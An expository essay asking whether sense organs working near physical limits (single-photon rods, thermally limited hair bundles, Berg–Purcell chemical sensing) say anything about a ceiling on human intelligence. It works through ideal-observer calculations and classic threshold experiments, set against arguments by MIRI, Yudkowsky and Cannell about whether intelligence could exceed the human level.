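# Senses at the physical limit and the question of a ceiling on intelligence

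## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some sense organs work close to physical limits. A physical limit is the best performance that the laws of physics allow on a stated task with stated inputs. Rods, the cells we use to see in dim light, respond to single photons, the smallest amount of light there is. The ear, on the usual account, detects vibrations about as small as those that heat alone produces. Human reasoning shows no similar closeness to a physical limit. Nobody has found a law of physics that explains why people struggle to multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, and some writers infer that evolution left human intelligence far below what physics allows.

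The inference runs like this:

1. Natural selection has pushed some senses to physical limits, or close to them.
2. A trait that has reached its limit shows measurable signs of having done so.
3. Human cognition shows no such signs.
4. So human cognition is probably not at a limit.

Strictly, the conclusion needs only the claim about signs and the claim that cognition lacks them. The senses are evidence that such signs exist and that experimenters can find them. They also show that selection can carry a trait to a limit. That can also weaken the argument, because a reader who takes the eye as typical of what selection achieves has some reason to expect the brain to be at its limit too. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) starts from roughly that expectation about biology in general.

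Published versions of the argument are looser than the numbered one. MIRI's *The Problem*, a position paper from a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, denies that capabilities have a ceiling at the human level. It argues, among other things, that humans are far from optimal at mental arithmetic and that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, finds it bizarre to suppose that the brain uses computation as efficiently as any algorithm could. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky compares the brain's software for general intelligence with a molecule rather than a sense organ. The molecule is ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, which is ancient and may be close to perfectly efficient. The brain's software is recent and, Yudkowsky argues,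 nowhere near perfect efficiency.

Another view is that trade-offs may limit human cognition, because a better brain would require the body to give up something more valuable. Cannell holds that the brain is already near its limits. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replies that it is far below them. That view fits the argument's conclusion, but it is based on energy use, not the senses.

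### What the observation about the senses covers

The first premise owes much to the physicist William Bialek, who has collected near-limit cases since a review in 1987. His *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (2004) lists eyes that count single photons, ears that detect vibrations comparable to Brownian motion (the jitter of small particles caused by heat), chemical sensors that count single molecules, and heat sensors that respond to thousandths of a degree. Bialek calls the general idea that organisms may work at or near physical limits "perhaps dangerously mystical".

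In *Thinking about the brain*, Bialek (2002) leaves "intelligent" as an informal word and looks for something measurable. The regularity he finds is in perception. Noise at the sensory input limits how reliable a percept can be, and in several cases the brain comes close to that limit. This holds beyond the receptor cells. One of the best cases is a neuron that estimates motion in the fly's brain, four layers of cells behind the eye, so some computation happens between the light and the estimate. Still, estimating motion from a noisy image is very different from planning or proving a theorem.

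Bialek also worried that the evidence might be just a list of examples. The brain is not a general-purpose computer and does some tasks better than others, so we can't predict how well it plays chess from its near-perfect photon counting. Thirteen years later, in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, Bialek (2015) was still asking whether the cases are isolated or typical. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) makes a similarly careful claim, that the examples suggest organisms *can* reach performance close to what physics allows. That is enough for the argument about intelligence, because its first premise is only about some senses.

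### Three limits for one eye

"Limit" has at least three meanings in this debate, and whether an eye is at its limit can depend on which one is used. Suppose that tissue in an eye absorbs or scatters three of every four photons that enter the pupil, and the rest reach rods that count them almost perfectly. The figure of three in four is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Bialek notes that the real loss is hard to determine because scattering and absorption are uncertain.

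The first standard for judging an eye is the *device limit*, the best performance that physics allows any device. Every eye falls far short of it. A telescope with a mirror a metre wide collects far more light than a pupil does, and a camera can keep its shutter open for an hour.

The *input limit* is the best that physics allows given what the organ has to work with, such as a pupil of a certain width and a certain observation time. Most claims about near-perfect senses are of this type. For example, *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* describes the resolution of insect eyes as close to the diffraction limit, which is the blur that light acquires in passing through a very small lens. A bigger lens would blur the light less. How close a sense comes to its input limit also depends on where we say the input begins. The imaginary eye wastes three quarters of its input if we start at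 the pupil, but is almost perfect if we start at the rods. Giving only one of these descriptions would mislead the reader.

The *materials limit* is the best that anything built from living cells could do. If no tissue that cells can grow and keep alive would let more light through, the eye would be at its materials limit while well short of its input limit. Physics Today's *Photoreceptors carburetors and intelligent design* appeals to this kind of limit when it attributes the roundabout chain of reactions in a photoreceptor partly to what cells can achieve with proteins. Materials limits are much harder to calculate than the others because, although the statistics of photons are well understood, we don't know everything a cell could be made to build.

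The debate about brains has the same ambiguity. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that Cannell's argument shifts from what thermodynamics forbids to what engineers find impractical. In the comments on that essay, Cannell accepted part of the objection and agreed that the claim should read "limits for conventional computation". The device limit matters most to the question of whether a machine could out-think people, while the materials limit matters most to whether evolution had finished improving the brain.

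### Ideal observers and efficiency

Measuring how close an eye comes to a limit requires a standard of perfect performance. The usual standard is the ideal observer, a mathematical model of a decision-maker that uses all the information in its input and makes as few errors as possible. Even an ideal observer makes errors, because photons arrive at random. A faint flash sometimes delivers no more light than darkness or the background would have, and no processing of the input can then reliably tell them apart.

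Bialek works through the simplest case. The observer receives a number *x*, say a photon count. On flash trials *x* comes from one probability distribution, P₊(x), and on blank trials from another, P₋(x). The observer answers "flash" whenever *x* exceeds a threshold θ. The chance of a correct answer is greatest when

P(+) · P₊(θ) = P(−) · P₋(θ),

where P(+) and P(−) are the probabilities that a trial has a flash or is blank. If the two are equally likely, the best threshold lies where the two curves cross. If flashes become rare, it moves up, because a middling count is now more likely to be background. A person who misses faint flashes may therefore have nothing wrong with their eyes. They may be setting the threshold sensibly.

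How well anyone can do depends on how far apart the two distributions lie. The standard measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the random fluctuations. An observer's efficiency is then

efficiency = (d′ observed / d′ ideal)².

Squaring the ratio of the observer's d′ to the ideal d′ makes efficiency a measure of the share of information used. When an observer pools independent samples, d′ grows only as the square root of their number, so someone with half the ideal d′ performs as well as an ideal observer given a quarter of the data.

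In the imaginary eye, a steady background sends an average of 400 photons through the pupil during the observation time, and the flash adds 40. Random photon counts have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average, here 20, so an ideal observer at the pupil has d′ = 40/20 = 2. (This ignores the small extra fluctuation from the flash itself.) A quarter of the photons reach the rods, 100 from the background and 10 from the flash. The standard deviation there is 10, so d′ is 1. With flashes on half the trials, the ideal observer at the pupil would be right about 84% of the time, and a perfect reader of the rods about 69%. An eye that reads its rods perfectly therefore has half the ideal observer's sensitivity, measured as d′. Its efficiency is 25% measured from the pupil, which equals the share of photons that reached the rods, and 100% measured from the rods onward.

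Bialek reports that the fly's motion neurons have a precision within a factor of two of the limit that receptor noise and diffraction blur impose, which is impressive for cells so deep in the brain. But if precision here means something like d′, efficiency is the square of that ratio, and a shortfall of a full factor of two would be an efficiency of 25%. The same cell could then be described as "close to the limit" or as using a quarter of the information. Energy efficiency is a different ratio. The near-perfect score that Yudkowsky gives ATP synthase is one amount of energy divided by another, and involves no squaring and no observer.

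Calculating an ideal observer's performance also requires knowing the noise level at the input, and for humans this is often unknown. Bialek notes that this noise is hard to calibrate in human vision except when people are counting single photons, and that there are fewer direct tests of optimality in human perception than one might like.

### Ceilings, local optima and trade-offs

A trait can stop improving for reasons unrelated to physical limits. It has reached a hard ceiling only if no possible design for a system of the stated kind could do better. The statistics of the 400 background photons set a hard ceiling for every detector that collects light through that pupil for that length of time, no matter how the retina is arranged.

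A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, although a very different design might be better. In vertebrate eyes, for example, light crosses layers of nerve cells before it reaches the rods. An engineer could turn the retina around, but natural selection would have to get there by small steps, each at least as good as the last, and a half-turned retina might be useless. Biologists disagree about whether the turned version would be an improvement. *Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?*, an essay on a neuroscience blog, argues more generally that evolution depends on its own history, unlike a search over all possible designs.

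In a trade-off, improving one useful quantity worsens another. Heras and Laughlin, in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, modelled two types of compound eye and one simple eye in which lenses and receptors compete for the same resources. Each type had a best split, which captured the most information for the investment, and the insects they examined seem to invest efficiently, with more going to receptors than to optics. An eye at the best split could have better optics or more receptors, but only by giving up some of the other. Someone who tested only the lens would find that it could be better, and might wrongly conclude that selection had done little to improve it.

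This is a problem for the premise that a trait at its limit shows measurable signs. The signs are easy to recognise at a hard ceiling, where performance matches a value that someone calculated in advance. Selection can also stop improving a trait because it is stuck at a local optimum or balanced in a trade-off, and its performance then may not match any such value. MIRI's example is the birth canal, which can widen only so much before it hinders walking on two legs and which, on MIRI's account, limited the growth of the human brain. That kind of obstacle stops evolution but not engineers, because childbirth does not limit the size of a data centre.

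Variation between individuals is not a simple guide to how close brains are to a ceiling either. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) finds, across several biological systems and some artificial neural networks, that many combinations of parameters are only weakly constrained near an optimum. Two brains could therefore be wired quite differently and both be close to the best achievable performance, though not if their performance differed greatly.

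### What would count as the limit of cognition

*Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) sets out what a claim of optimality requires. One has to name a quantity X that matters in the organism's life and explain which constraints keep X from growing without end. Ideally, one can then measure X and compare it with the theoretical maximum. Photon counting meets this standard, but for cognition it is hard to name X.

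There is no agreed measure of intelligence. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* cites the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described intelligence as the sophisticated groping people do when they don't know what to do, and the neurobiologist Horace Barlow, who described it as making a guess that uncovers some new underlying order. Neither definition provides a unit of measurement. Intelligence tests do produce numbers, but Barlow complained, as Bialek repeats, that people tend to define intelligence as whatever the tests measure. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and no one has derived a maximum for it from physics.

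One can choose a more physical measure, but there are several, and they give very different results. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* separates efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuit size and the amount of data needed for learning, and sets aside a further kind, the quality of the learned software. Cannell estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its energy limit, given its size, but a million times slower than a digital computer. Cannell thinks the slowness is a sensible use of a small energy budget. That may be right, but it is a claim about a trade-off, and someone who cares about speed will rate the same brain very differently.

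Performance limits are easier to define for single tasks. When a person judges which of two noisy sources produced a pattern, their d′ can be compared with that of an ideal observer. In mental arithmetic, logic determines the right answer, but a wrong sum does not show how well any brain of that size could have done in the time. For much of what people admire as intelligence, such as choosing a good experiment or seeing that an analogy is misleading, nobody has defined a best possible score. The premise that cognition shows no signs of a limit therefore covers both tasks on which people have been measured against a bound and fallen short, and tasks that have no bound to measure them against. For the second group, signs of a limit are absent only because there is no test for them.

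## Calculating the physical limits of light, sound and chemical detection

Physicists can calculate a physical limit on sensing without first measuring an animal. They need to specify the task, the random fluctuations that physics adds to the signal, and the time and size available to the sensor. The well-known calculations for light, sound and chemicals all rest on assumptions that a living sense organ may not satisfy.

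### Light

Photons from an ordinary lamp arrive independently of one another. If a flash delivers M photons on average, the chance that one particular flash delivers exactly *n* follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*n*) = e^(−M) · Mⁿ / *n*!

Suppose an observer answers "yes" whenever the rods count at least K photons. The chance of seeing the flash is then one minus the chance of counting fewer than K. If K is 6 and the mean count M is also 6, the chances of counting 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 photons add up to about 45%, so the observer sees the flash 55% of the time. When M is 3 the figure is 8%, and when M is 12 it is 98%. The observer's answers to identical flashes vary even though the rule is fixed, because the number of photons counted varies.

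An experimenter knows how much light reaches the pupil but not what fraction of it the rods count. *Photon counting in vision*, a textbook chapter, explains why not knowing this fraction matters little. Random losses turn one Poisson stream into another with a smaller average, so an eye that counts 5% of the light from a flash behaves exactly like an eye that counts 20% of the light from a flash four times dimmer. Here are two such eyes, both with K = 6 and with invented percentages of light.

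| Average photons at the pupil | Eye that counts 5% | Eye that counts 20% | Average of the two eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | under 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 30 | under 1% | 55% | 28% |
| 60 | 8% | 98% | 53% |
| 120 | 55% | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 240 | 98% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The second column of chances is the first moved up by two rows. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for intensity, the two curves have the same shape and one sits to the left of the other. Only K changes the shape. With K = 6, a fourfold increase in light raises the chance of seeing from 8% to 98%, whereas with K = 1 the same rise takes about 44 times as much light. The steepness of the curve therefore reveals K even if nobody knows how much light was lost. (The first fits to human answers gave values of 5 to 7.)

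The last column shows how this method can go wrong. Averaging the two eyes produces a shallower curve, and fitting its middle stretch would suggest a threshold of one or two photons, although each eye needs six. Lapses of attention can also flatten a curve. The curve's shape indicates K only if photon statistics cause nearly all the variation in the answers.

An eye with a threshold of six photons falls well short of the physical limit. A flash that delivers three photons on average delivers none 5% of the time, and an empty flash is identical to darkness. An eye that never gives false alarms can therefore see such a flash at most 95% of the time, while an observer who needs six photons sees it only 8% of the time. A high threshold is still sensible because of dark noise, meaning signals that arise in the eye without light and that the brain can't tell from real photon signals. If an average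 of one dark event fell within the observation time, an observer who accepted any single event would report a flash on 63% of blank trials. Requiring six events would cut that to fewer than one in a thousand.

Rods can count single photons because a photon of visible light carries much more energy than the typical thermal energy of a molecule. At a wavelength of 500 nanometres, a photon carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is about 93 times the thermal energy, kT, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The chance that random molecular motion concentrates an energy E in one place falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), so it is extremely unlikely to concentrate 93 kT.

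The photon carries more energy than a response requires. According to *The physics of hearing* (2014), which compares the ear with the eye, changing the shape of the light-absorbing molecule in a rod takes about 55 kT. That is low enough for a photon to trigger the change reliably, and high enough that heat triggers it by accident in a given molecule only once every thousand years or so on average. An infrared photon with a wavelength of 10 micrometres would carry less than 5 kT. A warm eye that responded to such small energies would fire constantly in the dark.

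### Sound

Sound has energy quanta too, but at 1,000 hertz each one carries less than a billionth of kT. Thermal noise makes them hopeless to count, so the usual calculation for the ear treats the sensor as a spring shaken by heat.

The sensor here is the hair bundle, a tuft on top of a cell in the inner ear that converts tiny deflections into electrical signals. A spring of stiffness κ that moves by a distance *x* stores an energy of ½κ*x*². In thermal equilibrium the average of this energy is ½kT. Setting the two equal gives the typical size of the jitter:

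*x* = √(kT/κ)

For a stiffness of 1 millinewton per metre, this is √(4.3 × 10⁻²¹ / 10⁻³), or about 2 nanometres. A bundle half as stiff would jitter by about 3 nanometres. *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin, 2025) reports measured values of 3 to 4 nanometres for bullfrog and turtle bundles that experimenters had separated from the structures above them, so the formula gives estimates close to the measurements for isolated cells.

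Stiffening the bundle makes the signal harder to detect. Quadrupling the stiffness halves the jitter but cuts the bundle's response to a steady force by a factor of four.

The faintest audible sounds seem to move the basilar membrane, the strip of tissue that carries the hair cells, by only about 0.1 nanometres, a twentieth of the 2-nanometre jitter. A filter can still pick out a pure tone this small, because the tone has a single frequency while the jitter is spread over many. Suppose, for simplicity, that the jitter is spread evenly over a range of 1,000 hertz. Variances add, so a filter that passes a slice 1 hertz wide lets through a thousandth of the variance. The jitter in that slice is 2/√1000, or about 0.06 nanometres, which is smaller than a 0.1-nanometre vibration at that frequency.

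Such narrow filtering is slow, because a filter 1 hertz wide needs about a second to respond. One can do the same calculation without frequency. If the jitter is no longer correlated with its earlier value after about a millisecond, a second allows 1,000 independent measurements of the bundle, and averaging them reduces the error by a factor of √1000. An ear that averages for only 0.2 seconds gets 200 measurements, which leaves an error of 0.14 nanometres. Averaging across four bundles with independent jitter would halve that error.

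"Below the thermal noise" can therefore mean below the total jitter or below the noise floor, which is what remains after the best possible averaging in the time available. Detecting a signal smaller than the total jitter breaks no physical law, but no sensor can reliably detect a signal far below the noise floor. Bergevin and colleagues rate the claim that ears hear below thermal noise as "unclear". Nobody knows how far heat moves the bundles in a living mammal's cochlea, and many cells contribute to hearing a faint sound, so a comparison based on one bundle may be misleading.

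*The physics of hearing* lists at least seven ways that ears tune to particular frequencies across different animals, from the mechanical resonance of the basilar membrane to synapses that pass on some frequencies better than others. Resonance helps because a tone at the right frequency pushes in step with the spring and builds up a larger motion over many cycles, while random pushes partly cancel. Resonance alone does not reduce the total jitter of a passive spring, which depends only on temperature and stiffness.

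The formula also assumes that the bundle is passive and in equilibrium with its surroundings. A living hair bundle uses energy to amplify its own motion, so √(kT/κ) is a benchmark for it rather than a strict bound. The amplifier also adds noise, and models disagree about how much. In the model in *Two adaptation processes in auditory hair cells*, where detectability is measured by the motion at the sound's frequency, the main source of noise is the surrounding fluid. Noise from the channels opening and closing is negligible because they switch faster than the bundle oscillates. An analysis cited in *The physics of hearing* finds instead that channel noise dominates. A calculated limit for the working ear depends on which of these is right at the frequency being considered.

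At least one claim in this area was badly mistaken. *Quantum noise and the threshold of hearing* (1985) argued that the ear's sensitivity reaches a limit set by the uncertainty principle. Heat would normally swamp any quantum effect, so the receptor cell would have to keep its detecting parts as quiet as if they were at absolute zero. Bergevin and colleagues attribute the claim to Bialek and say it turned out to be wrong. The error was in thinking that the uncertainty principle, which is as secure as any law in physics, is what limits the ear.

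### Chemicals

Many bacteria find food by sensing whether the concentration of a chemical rises or falls as they swim. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell asked how precisely a cell could measure a concentration at all. Molecules wander at random, so the number near the cell fluctuates even if the concentration stays constant. The short version of the argument that Mugler and Rose (2026) give in *Cell sensing* goes as follows:

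1. A cell of size *a*, in fluid with *c* molecules per unit of volume, has about N = *ca*³ molecules within reach.
2. The number follows the Poisson distribution, so it varies by about √N. A single look at the molecules therefore has a relative error of about 1/√N.
3. Diffusion replaces these molecules with fresh ones in a time of about *a*²/D, where D measures how quickly the molecules spread. In a time T the cell gets about DT/*a*² independent looks.
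4. Averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of looks.

The result is

relative error ≈ 1/√(*ca*³ × DT/*a*²) = 1/√(D*ac*T).

At a concentration of one nanomolar, a cubic micrometre of fluid contains 0.6 molecules on average. For a small molecule with a D of 1,000 square micrometres per second, diffusion replaces the molecules around a cell of radius 1 micrometre every millisecond. The cell therefore samples the fluid 1,000 times in one second and counts about 600 molecules, which gives a relative error of 1/√600, or about 4%. At one micromolar there are a thousand times as many molecules, and the error falls to about 0.13%.

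A larger cell has far more molecules within reach, but they take longer to replace, so doubling the radius cuts the error by only about 30%.

The argument ignores numerical factors, which depend on how the cell counts molecules. *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?* (Aquino, Wingreen and Endres, 2015) compares two idealised cells. One lets molecules drift in and out and counts those inside it, with an error of about 1.8% in the nanomolar example. The other absorbs every molecule that touches its surface, and its error is about 1.15%. The absorber is more accurate because it never counts the same molecule twice. A sensor that is "perfect" in one calculation can therefore be less accurate than a different design.

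Real cells detect molecules with receptors. Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell would average the fraction of time a receptor is occupied, but later work found that this averaging wastes information. A receptor's empty periods are shorter at higher concentrations because molecules arrive sooner, but the length of its occupied periods depends only on how tightly the molecule binds. A cell that used only the empty periods could halve the variance of its concentration estimate, reducing the error after 100 binding events from 14% to 10%.

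Bialek and Setayeshgar, in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, took a different route. They treated the binding of a molecule to a receptor as a process in thermal equilibrium and calculated its noise from the general laws of heat. Whatever the binding rates, the relative error of a receptor of size *a* can't fall below 1/√(πD*ac*T), which is the Berg–Purcell formula with an extra factor of π. They also showed why adding receptors eventually stops helping. Neighbouring receptors sample the same wandering molecules, so their errors become correlated. For receptors with a radius of 1 nanometre, spaced around a ring with a radius of 1 micrometre, their formula implies that after the first 2,000 or so, no number of extra receptors could reduce the error by more than about 30%. (This takes a geometric factor in the formula to be one.)

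There is still some dispute about what this floor means. Aquino and colleagues argue that Bialek and Setayeshgar's diffusion term is an additional noise rather than the Berg–Purcell limit, and that it arises because a molecule that leaves a receptor can wander back and bind again. They think a later calculation by Kaizu and colleagues gives the right answer for a receptor that averages its occupancy. In all these formulas, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the time available. They differ by modest factors, which matter for a claim that a cell comes within a factor of two of its limit.

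Dropping the assumption that the concentration is constant makes a bigger difference. As Mora and Nemenman (2019) point out in *Physical limit to concentration sensing in a changing environment*, a cell has little reason to measure something that never changes. If the concentration drifts at random, old measurements go out of date, so the cell has to average for long enough to count enough molecules, but not so long that it includes outdated measurements.

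Suppose that 1,000 molecules bind each second and that the concentration takes a time τ of about 10 seconds to change substantially. The best averaging time is then about 0.1 seconds, the geometric mean of τ and the time between bindings. In that time 100 molecules bind, which gives an error of about 10%. The original formula would allow an error of 1% if the cell averaged over the full 10 seconds. The best error scales as (Dacτ)^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times the concentration, compared with four times under the original formula. Mora and Nemenman designed a simple chemical network that could reach this bound, but they describe the idea that cells use one as speculative.

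### From a limit to a living cell

The Berg–Purcell formula gives a physical limit against which to compare a cell's performance, but it does not show that any cell reaches that limit. Berg and Purcell calculated that a bacterium must swim for at least about a second to tell whether a concentration is rising or falling. They noticed that bacteria swim for about a second between turns, and concluded that they sense almost as well as physics allows. In 2024, *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* still argued that bacteria navigate so reliably that they must count every molecule that reaches them. Direct measurements, including those in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, have since shown that *E. coli* acquires far less information than the limit allows.

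That is a reason to be more careful with other cases where the evidence is a match between the minimum time needed and the time observed. Mugler and Rose describe two. Amoebae would need to average for at least three seconds to follow a chemical gradient as well as they do, and they take about that long to respond. Some cancer cells move downstream by sensing a chemical that they themselves release. They would need at least 15 hours to sense the flow with an error of 30%, and researchers see them migrate over about 15 hours. These cells may well be close to their limits, but a cell can take the minimum time for some other reason and still waste most of the information, as *E. coli* seems to.

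Cells may also not need all the precision that physics permits. A similar argument gives a limit for sensing temperature. For a cell 1 micrometre in size in water, the limit is an error of a few parts in a billion after one second. Some bacteria that sense temperature through pairs of proteins have an error of around 10%. We can learn almost nothing about the cell from the physical limit here, because the cell's own parts are far noisier than the water. For *E. coli*, Mugler and Rose suggest that other needs may take priority over sensing, or that poor information may not make a bacterium much worse at finding food.

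Cells can also do better than the limit calculated for a single, passive sensor. Groups of cells can pool their measurements. A yeast cell looking for a mate secretes an enzyme that destroys some of the chemical it is trying to detect, which leaves fewer molecules to count but steepens the gradient. A cell that acts as soon as it has enough evidence, instead of waiting for a fixed time, can in theory decide two or three times faster, and more than ten times faster in one model of embryo development. Because these strategies change the problem, the physical limit has to be recalculated for them.

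### Why reasoning has no comparable calculation

The calculations for light, sound and chemicals all ask how well a sensor can detect or estimate some quantity from a noisy input with known statistics. Most of what we call reasoning is different. When a person multiplies two four-digit numbers, the digits are legible, so noise in the input can't explain a wrong answer. An ideal observer would get every product right, because its definition sets no limit on computation.

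To set a useful limit for such tasks, we would have to count the steps they require. This is easy for some narrow problems, such as sorting ten cards by comparing two at a time. The cards can start in 3,628,800 different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can tell apart at most 2^*k* orders. Since 2²¹ is less than 3,628,800 and 2²² is more, any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 22 of them in the worst case. To get a limit on human card-sorting, we would also need to know how many comparisons a brain can make per second and how many it can make at once. Both depend on brain tissue, and we don't know the best values that living tissue could reach.

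Physics sets some bounds on information processing itself. In *Thermodynamic limits to information harvesting by sensory systems*, Bo, Del Giudice and Celani (2014) consider a sensor attached to a simple memory, such as a cell whose receptors switch a pool of proteins on or off. They prove that the information the memory holds about past detections, beyond what the sensor's present state reveals, cannot exceed the entropy (roughly, the disorder) that the memory's operation adds to the world. A memory in thermal equilibrium would add no entropy, so it could hold none of this extra information. The result is related to the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit.

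The number of states also limits the memory. If all that matters is how many of 1,000 proteins are switched on, there are 1,001 possible states, so the pool can hold at most about 10 bits. These bounds apply to how much a device can store and the resources this takes, but they don't determine whether the stored information about the past is useful.

To calculate a limit on reasoning in general, someone would have to specify which problems count, how often each comes up, how bad a wrong answer is, and what the reasoner knows beforehand. Physics determines the statistics of photons and diffusing molecules, but it does not determine any of these. If they were chosen by convention, one could in principle ask what best score a device of a given size and power could achieve. A different convention would give a different best score, and possibly a different best design.

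## Threshold experiments on the faintest light and sound

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne of Columbia University measured the faintest flash that people can see. Their seven subjects adapted to the dark, looked to one side so the light would land where rods are dense, and reported whether they saw each brief blue-green flash. The threshold, defined as the flash a subject saw 60% of the time, ranged from 54 to 148 photons at the cornea, the front surface of the eye.

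Hecht and colleagues estimated that the cornea reflects about 4% of those photons, the lens and fluids absorb about half of the rest, and the rods absorb at most a fifth of those that reach the retina. The rods therefore absorb just under 10% of the original photons, or about 5 to 14 at threshold. The shape of the seeing curve, which doesn't depend on how much light is lost, gave a threshold K of 5 to 7 photons.

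The agreement between these estimates helped make the experiment famous. But Teich, Prucnal and colleagues pointed out in *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold* (1982) that nobody had directly counted the photons the retina absorbed.

The experiment's conclusion that individual rods respond to single photons is safer. The flash covered about 500 rods. If six photons land among them at random, the chance that any rod receives two is about 3%, and even with 14 photons it is only about 17%. People could not have seen these flashes if a rod needed two photons to respond, and later recordings confirmed that rods respond to one.

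Other experiments have found similar thresholds. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a retrospective on the 1942 work, lists seven human studies up to 2016, with average thresholds of 43 to 110 photons at the cornea. It also describes mice that earned water by leaving a running wheel when they saw a flash. The mice needed about 31 photons for a small target. One mouse responded to 8% of flashes that delivered 11 or 12 photons on average, compared with 1% of blank trials.

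### Dark noise and false alarms

At about the same time as Hecht's group, the Dutch physicist van der Velden did a similar experiment and found that the eye needs two photons (K = 2), whereas Hecht's group found six. A threefold difference seems odd for similar experiments on human eyes.

In 1956 Horace Barlow proposed that the two groups of subjects differed in how willing they were to report a flash that wasn't there. Hecht's group included blank trials and wanted observers who almost never reported a flash on them, while Van der Velden accepted some false alarms. Because of dark noise, observers who must avoid false alarms need a higher threshold.

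Bialek assumes that heat triggers a molecule of rhodopsin, the light-absorbing pigment in rods, about once every 1,000 years. A rod contains about a billion of these molecules, so it sends a false signal once or twice a minute. Bialek estimates a total of roughly ten false signals from the rods involved in seeing a flash, over the time it takes to see it. For 500 rods and 0.3 seconds, the total is between 2.5 and 5.

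If the dark noise averages 5 signals, an observer who says "yes" only at 12 or more gives a false alarm on about 0.5% of blanks and needs a flash to add about 7 photons to reach that count on average. An observer who says "yes" at 7 or more gives false alarms on 24% of blanks but needs only 2 extra photons. If the noise averages 2.5 signals, observers with similar false-alarm rates need about 5.5 and 1.5 extra photons. Barlow's explanation can therefore account for a difference of the right size without an exact figure for the noise.

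It also predicts that one person should be able to move between the two thresholds. Barlow tested this by letting observers answer "yes" or "maybe". As Field, Sampath and Rieke (2005) recount in *Retinal Processing Near Absolute Threshold*, the "maybe" answers had a lower threshold and more false alarms. Barbara Sakitt later asked subjects to rate each flash from 0 to 6 and found the same trade-off across six cut-offs.

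Teich and colleagues asked their subjects to be "more daring". Cautious subjects needed between 127 and 147 photons at the cornea to see 60% of flashes, and daring ones needed between 42 and 82. Teich and colleagues summarise the trade-off as 147 photons with a 1% false-alarm rate, or 34 photons with a 33% rate.

Subjects detected dimmer flashes when they were daring mainly because they required less evidence before saying yes. If the noise follows a bell curve, seeing 60% of flashes with 1% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6, while the same success rate with 33% false alarms corresponds to about 0.7. The light fell by a factor of 4.3 and d′ by a factor of 3.7, so subjects got about as much evidence from each photon in both conditions. At the extreme, Teich's model implies that people can "see" a single photon at the retina 60% of the time, but with false alarms on 55% of blanks,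 which is only slightly better than guessing.

### Why the eye uses only a few per cent of the light

The quantum efficiency of the eye as a whole is the share of photons at the cornea that contribute to seeing. Field and colleagues give a range of 3% to 6% from behaviour. Measurements of scattering and absorption inside the eye suggest that the rods absorb 10% to 30% of the photons. (Scientific American's *People May Sense Single Photons* is more pessimistic, and says that over 90% never even reach a rod.)

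Optical losses therefore account for most of the missing light, but behaviour suggests a further loss of about two- to tenfold.

Some of the retina's signal loss may be useful, because discarding signals can improve vision. On a moonless night, only about one rod in 10,000 receives a photon during the time over which it adds up light. If the retina summed the output of every rod, noise from the other 9,999 could swamp the signal. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) describes circuits that reject weak or isolated signals, which removes much noise but also loses many real photons.

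The missing light may also be partly an artefact of how experimenters infer efficiency. Hecht's method assumes that the only randomness is in the number of photons. If each absorbed photon instead produces a variable number of nerve signals, half a signal on average, the total fluctuates more, in proportion to its size, than the photon count does. With Poisson statistics at both stages, the signals from 30 photons vary proportionally as much as a perfect count of 10 photons would. An experimenter who ignored the second stage could conclude that the eye had used only a third as many photons as it really had. Teich and colleagues fitted their data with this kind of noise and an efficiency of 20%, well within the range that the optical measurements suggest.

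The observer's state of mind matters too. Manasseh, de Balthasar and colleagues (2013), in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, repeated a version of the 1942 experiment while recording electrical brain activity from the scalps of 12 volunteers. Brain activity before a flash differed between flashes that the volunteers saw and identical ones they missed. Random photon arrivals can't explain that difference, so some of the variation in seeing arises beyond the rods. Manasseh and colleagues give attention and motivation a major role in the eye's low efficiency, but the recordings alone can't support that claim, because they show that brain state affects seeing without showing how many photons' worth of information is lost. The researchers also told the volunteers to respond only when completely confident, which would lower the number of flashes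 reported however good their eyes were.

### Can people see a single photon?

Ordinary dim light makes it hard to test whether a person can see a single photon. A flash that averages one photon contains none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, so a person who sees the flash may have received more than one.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a crystal that occasionally converts one photon into a pair. One photon from each pair went to a camera and the other towards the subject's eye. If the camera registered exactly one photon, the crystal had almost certainly sent one photon towards the eye.

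Three men in their twenties took part after several training sessions each. In every trial they heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart, one of which marked the moment when a photon might arrive. They chose the sound they thought had marked the photon, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned whether they were correct. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 were single-photon trials, and subjects were correct in 51.6% of those (P = 0.0545). Pure guessing would do at least this well about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Adding the results of a similar experiment with ordinary light averaging one photon lowered the combined P value to 0.014. When subjects gave the highest confidence rating, they were correct 60% of the time (P = 0.001). The evidence for single-photon vision from the special light source therefore depends on the confident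 answers.

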